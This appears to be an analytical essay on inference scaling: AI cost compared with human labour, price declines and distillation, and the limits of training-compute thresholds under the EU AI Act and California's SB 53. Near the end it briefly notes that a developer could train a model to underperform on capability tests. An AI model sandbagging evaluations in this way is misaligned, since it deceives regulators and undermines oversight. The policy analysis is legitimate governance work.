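Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objects to the way Ord counts inference. A person charges more for a day's work than for an hour's, and a model also needs more tokens for a larger task. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a human would charge. If a model moves from one-hour tasks at $4 to eight-hour tasks at $32, its cost rises eightfold but stays the same relative to a human's. Developers can repeat that kind of progress without the model becoming more expensive than a person. Greenblatt illustrated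 the argument with invented data and said he suspects, but has not shown, that it applies to 2025.

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) uses METR's data to test whether AI models are costing more per hour of human work. Ord took the hourly costs from a METR chart of time horizon against spending. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. At their cheapest point, models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer. At its full horizon of about 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising, but warned that METR had estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of o1.

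A later analysis on Redwood's blog, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting …*, used the costs of individual tasks instead. For current frontier models, successful runs on tasks near the model's time horizon cost about 3% of what a human would charge, and this ratio showed no upward trend across models. Capping spending at 1/32 of human cost barely slowed progress, and time horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months under all the caps tested.

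The analysis also explains much of the disagreement with Ord. To reach a two-hour horizon on METR's chart, an agent needs a budget large enough to succeed at some much longer tasks, and Ord divided that budget by two hours. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, whereas Ord's method implies a budget of more than $10. The chart also shows how an agent performs when METR cuts it off early. Greenblatt pointed out, and Ord accepted, that an agent could do better than this on a small budget.

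The per-task data are better evidence on this question, but they have their own bias, since models may succeed mostly on tasks that happen to be cheap. Including failed runs raised the costs of o1 and o3 noticeably, though the overall trend stayed flat. Most of the tasks are also pass-or-fail. On open-ended work, METR expects agents' returns to flatten sooner than humans' as spending rises. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* …, METR estimated that human work on speeding up the training of a small language model cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement, but called the figure very uncertain. An agent is worth paying for on such a project only while its next 1% improvement costs less than a human's.

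If a model costs 3% as much as the person it replaces, raising spending to the person's cost would multiply inference by about 33. Under Ord's rule, that is equivalent to 12 times more pretraining, or about a year and a half of growth at the fivefold annual rate. Further increases would make the model more expensive than the person.

### Falling prices and distillation

An expensive gain can become cheap later. In February 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, but its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a faster decline of about 13-fold a year for a given benchmark score.

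Estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which the expected cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.2-fold on the 2024 AIME. It also finds that the price of the best available performance keeps rising even as any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. A forecast should therefore give one date for when a capability first appears and another for when it becomes affordable. A capability that first requires 100 times the normal inference budget would reach the normal price in about 1.8 years if prices fell 13-fold a year, and in about 2.9 years if they fell fivefold.

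Ord's estimate for the o3 preview depends heavily on how fast costs fall. In January 2025, he assumed a fourfold fall each year and calculated that the preview would need about five years to close a thousandfold gap with human cost on ARC-AGI puzzles. If costs fell 13-fold a year, it would need about 2.7 years.

Part of the price decline comes from distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a more capable or more expensive one. A frontier model writes long, successful chains of reasoning, and a smaller model learns to imitate them. The developer pays for the long reasoning once, and each later user pays less. Cheaper chips and more efficient software also lower prices, so a forecaster who uses the overall price decline shouldn't count them again. Epoch AI cautions that distilled models can be brittle and tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so prices for real work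 may fall more slowly.

Developers could also use distillation to make the most capable models better. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It used search to choose better moves than its neural network would have chosen alone, trained the network to predict those moves, and repeated the process with the improved network. After 40 days, the network had a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with it. If the same loop worked for language models, developers could do the compute-heavy reasoning during training, and each round could start from a stronger model. Unlike Go, most useful work has no clear winner, and Ord stresses that the loop might stall quickly or work only where a computer can check the answers.

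### Do training trends understate progress?

Before o1, researchers had already argued that training compute doesn't account for all AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimated that techniques applied after pretraining, such as tool use or choosing among several answers, typically improved results on relevant benchmarks as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Their one-off cost was less than 10% of the cost of pretraining, though some raised inference costs by up to 100 times. Reasoning models fit this pattern. Their gain was equivalent to about 10 times more pretraining compute, and Ho and Berg think it probably required less than 20% more training compute.

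Epoch AI's index of overall model capability supports the same conclusion. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models, while estimated training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year. Non-reasoning models would probably have improved faster if developers hadn't moved much of their effort to reasoning models. Even so, a forecast made in 2024 from training FLOP alone would very likely have been too low for 2026.

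Ord argues that dependence on inference lengthens timelines. He expects compute to yield less progress once cheap reinforcement learning runs out, because longer reasoning makes every use more expensive. In a February 2026 discussion, *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, he said he expected appreciable slowing in 2027 or later rather than in 2026. It is therefore too early to test his prediction, and the strong progress of 2026 doesn't refute it.

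The supply of chips gives some support to his concern. A November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in computing capacity for AI agents at 4.6-fold over a year. If the number of tasks stayed constant and models became no more efficient, each task could use 4.6 times more inference, equivalent to about 2.9 times more pretraining under Ord's rule. If the number of tasks grew, the increase per task would be smaller. On these figures, inference could not increase 100-fold on every task each year, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the first jump from reasoning models as an annual trend.

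But the cost data are evidence against the stronger claim that recent progress already depends on unsustainable spending, at least for METR's software tasks. Because prices are falling, dependence on inference is also more likely to delay wide use of a capability by a few years than to block the capability altogether. Ord acknowledges that repeated distillation could shorten timelines. The best figure to watch is the ratio of AI cost to human cost at each new model's time horizon. If that ratio starts rising toward 1 in 2027, forecasters should expect measured time horizons to grow faster than the horizons employers can afford to use.

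## How to judge a rule based on training compute

A training-compute threshold is an amount of training compute, measured in FLOP, above which a model or its developer has extra legal duties. The 2024 result points to a weakness in these thresholds, because a model below one can sometimes match a model above it by using more compute on each answer. How serious this weakness is depends on how much extra inference compute a model can use effectively, and on whether regulators have other ways to regulate models below the threshold.

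### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Line | Effect of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, plus a revenue test for the developer | The developer has transparency duties | Enacted in 2025 |
| Biden administration's executive order on AI | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer had to report to the government | Revoked |

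In the EU, a developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model poses no systemic risk. Otherwise it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

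The AI Act requires the Commission to keep the threshold up to date and lets it do so without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2025), a reporter for the legal news service MLex, wrote in July that the Commission would brief member states on plans for an update. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported that by April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

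### What the law counts

The AI Act counts the "cumulative" compute used for training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret this as all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before deployment. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

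Some inference therefore counts, such as the compute a model uses to write answers during reinforcement learning. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, would include this compute because the answers depend on the model's current state in training. In the study's example, AlphaGo Zero used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it, so a total without inference would have left out more than 99% of that compute.

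Synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has generated, is harder to classify. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it unless the data are public. This includes compute spent on discarded samples, so a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Erben and colleagues would leave out any synthetic data that a developer could reuse to train other models. They compare generating it to building an ordinary dataset, and point out that the compute behind each example varies with how many samples the developer discarded. They also acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

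The choice of method can make a large difference. If a developer generates synthetic data with a model the same size as the one being trained, and keeps one token in ten, generating each kept token takes about 20 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes the usual 6. The Commission's method therefore gives 26 FLOP per parameter for each training token, while the method in the Joint Research Centre study gives 6. A model trained mostly on filtered synthetic data could exceed the threshold under the Commission's method but not under the study's. The Commission's method follows the law more closely and removes an easy way to stay under the threshold, but it relies on records of discarded data that only the developer has.

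Both methods leave out the compute used to train a teacher model in distillation, so a small model's total can stay low even if its teacher was far above the threshold. The Commission also excludes safety testing and failed experiments that produced only knowledge for the researchers.

Compute used for inference by users doesn't count toward the threshold. Erben and colleagues consider it outside the scope of thresholds aimed at developers because it happens after development. Including it would also shift the rule from what Ord describes as regulating dangerous objects to regulating dangerous uses of objects. A developer can report a model's training compute once, whereas inference compute depends on how much each user later chooses to use.

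Developers estimate their own training compute, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. They can multiply the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilization, or use the 6·N·D rule. Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, much less than the tenfold gap between the EU and California thresholds. Deliberate under-reporting is a bigger concern. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a November 2026 open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to verify compute use, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves.

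### Can inference carry a model past the line?

Ord's example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, that uses 10,000 times more inference compute than usual. At his exchange rate of 0.7, those four orders of magnitude of inference are equivalent to 2.8 orders of magnitude of pretraining, so the model performs like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, or about 6 × 10²⁶. Ord rounds this to 10²⁷. Estimates of the exchange rate range from 0.5 to 1, which puts the result between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸.

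The example assumes that the model can make good use of the full 10,000-fold increase in inference compute. Ord notes that many techniques plateau after a few orders of magnitude, and that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times more inference might waste most of it. He cites OpenAI's o3 as evidence that developers are raising this limit, because it used about 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. But the two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't show that one model can improve over the whole range. The o3 preview's two settings differed in compute by a factor of only 172.

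A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needs much less than 10,000 times as much inference to match one at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At a rate of 0.7, it would need about 27 times as much. In MIRI's comparison on graduate-level science questions, about 14 times as many tokens were enough. Gains of this size are well within what developers have shown, at least on tasks that reward long reasoning. Matching a 10²⁶ model would take about 720 times as much inference, and plateaus are a more serious obstacle at that scale.

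DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a real example of a capable model below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek pretrained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each token, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6·N·D rule. Erben and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 20% of R1's compute went to later training, which brings the total to roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 40% of the threshold. Even so, R1 performed about as well as o1 on reasoning benchmarks. By Ord's rule, less than four times as much inference would make up for the gap in training compute, and reasoning models often generate far more than four times as much text as ordinary ones.

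R1 is good evidence that the EU presumption can miss a strong model, but inference is only part of the reason. Erben and colleagues treat R1 and its base model as examples of algorithmic progress, in which better methods achieve the same capability with less training compute. This progress would weaken a fixed threshold even if models never reasoned at length.

### Why a few expensive tasks are the hardest to catch

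The inference load R, which measures how heavily a model is used, helps show which uses a threshold is likely to miss. Suppose Ord's 10²⁴ FLOP model has 100 billion parameters, which implies about 1.7 trillion training tokens. An ordinary 500-token answer then takes 10¹⁴ FLOP, and one with 10,000 times more inference takes 10¹⁸ FLOP.

A company that wants a billion such answers would need 10²⁷ FLOP, as much as training the much larger model in Ord's comparison. Counted in ordinary answers, R is about 0.3. At that scale, training the larger model starts to make economic sense, and a developer who trains it crosses the threshold. A company that wants only 1,000 answers needs 10²¹ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used to train the small model. R is then about 0.0000003, and there is no economic reason to train a larger model.

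Training-compute thresholds therefore work better for products with many users than for a small number of very valuable or dangerous tasks. The total cost of those tasks can be low even when each one is expensive, so the main limit is how much extra inference compute can improve the model's performance. As a result, average performance in ordinary use can be a poor guide to what a determined user could get from the same model.

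The same distinction applies to Ord's other predictions. After training a model, a developer can use the same chips to run many copies. If each copy needs 100 times more inference, the developer can start with only 1% as many, which would reduce the immediate effect of a very capable model. Stolen weights (a model's trained parameters) would be worth less to a thief who wants to run a large service, because the thief would still have to pay for the inference. Open weights would likewise be less useful to the public and less of a concern for large-scale misuse. But a person seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon needs good performance on only a few tasks, and inference scaling increases the number of models that could provide it.

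### From "breaking" thresholds to complicating them

Ord became less pessimistic about training-compute thresholds during 2025. In the early 2025 version of the paper, the heading on thresholds began with "Breaking the strategy", and the abstract predicted that a rapid shift to inference would "derail" governance that relies on them. The revised version from October, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), from the research organization GovAI, changed "Breaking" to "Complicate" and said that inference scaling could "potentially undermine" such measures. Both versions used the same numerical example.

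The revision adds a defense of thresholds. Models with a lot of training compute can use extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with large training runs. This fits the evidence that reasoning models gain more from inference when their pretraining is stronger. Ord still thinks the link between training compute and dangerous capabilities is weakening, but he no longer takes this as a reason to abandon thresholds.

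Erben and colleagues make a fuller case for training compute thresholds. They argue that a threshold should identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny rather than track a fixed level of capability. For that purpose, training compute has a practical advantage over any test of the finished model because developers know it early. They estimate that a developer can be sure of crossing the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins. Since such runs usually last months, a regulator has time to prepare an evaluation.

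The EU's current threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is probably too low to single out only a few models. Erben and colleagues' projections of how many models would exceed it at dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They also discuss setting it one order of magnitude below the largest known training run, which would give 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if that run is Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶.

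A higher threshold would make the workload manageable but leave more capable models below it. Under Ord's rule, a model trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP would need only about 27 times more inference to perform like one at 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues accept that some risky models will fall below the threshold and rely on the Commission's separate power under the AI Act to designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities or impact. R1's training compute would not prevent such a designation. However, the Commission would have to notice the model and have the staff to assess it, and the designation may come after the model is already in use.

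The defense also depends on developers continuing to train larger models. Erben and colleagues say thresholds would become ineffective if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them with further training that used little compute. They saw no sign of this in the overall growth of training compute, and Epoch AI's trend of fivefold annual growth still supports them. R1 shows how it could happen for individual models, since a modest amount of further training made an existing base model a much better reasoner.

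### What could supplement or replace a threshold

Ord suggests keeping a threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to use a lot of inference. R1 would exceed the lower threshold. But regulators would have to decide which kinds of training qualify, and Ord warns that this would blur a simple rule. Reasoning training is also now common, so the lower threshold could apply to a large share of new models and add to the workload that Erben and colleagues want to reduce.

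Rules could instead apply to companies, for example those above a certain revenue. Such a rule would cover all of a large developer's models, regardless of their training compute. SB 53 only partly does this, because it still has a compute threshold alongside its revenue test. A purely company-based rule would miss a small developer with a strong model, and Ord expects that inference scaling may give smaller companies more room to compete. It would also do little about an outsider who downloads an open model and spends heavily on running it for a few tasks.

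Rules that apply when models are used would address that spending more directly. They could, for instance, require cloud providers to check who is buying large amounts of compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules while models are in use, and finds that most build on technology already in commercial use. But inference is harder to oversee than training because customers can spread it across many smaller data centers. Ord therefore expects customer checks and data-center monitoring to become less effective as inference grows.

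Capability tests come closest to measuring what the law is meant to address, if the tester allows enough inference. Ord says that the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, already requires them to take inference compute into account. He also notes that the AI Act allows regulators to rely more on capabilities, while SB 53 does not. But Erben and colleagues point out that nobody can test a model before it exists, that results vary with how the tester writes the prompts, and that a developer could train a model to underperform. Tests therefore work better as a second step after a compute threshold than as a replacement for it.

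Such a test is informative only if the regulator specifies an inference budget. The budget should reflect what a determined user might spend on one task, because a budget based on ordinary use would miss the few expensive tasks that training-compute thresholds also miss. The regulator also needs to review the budget regularly, because falling prices let more people afford the same result each year.
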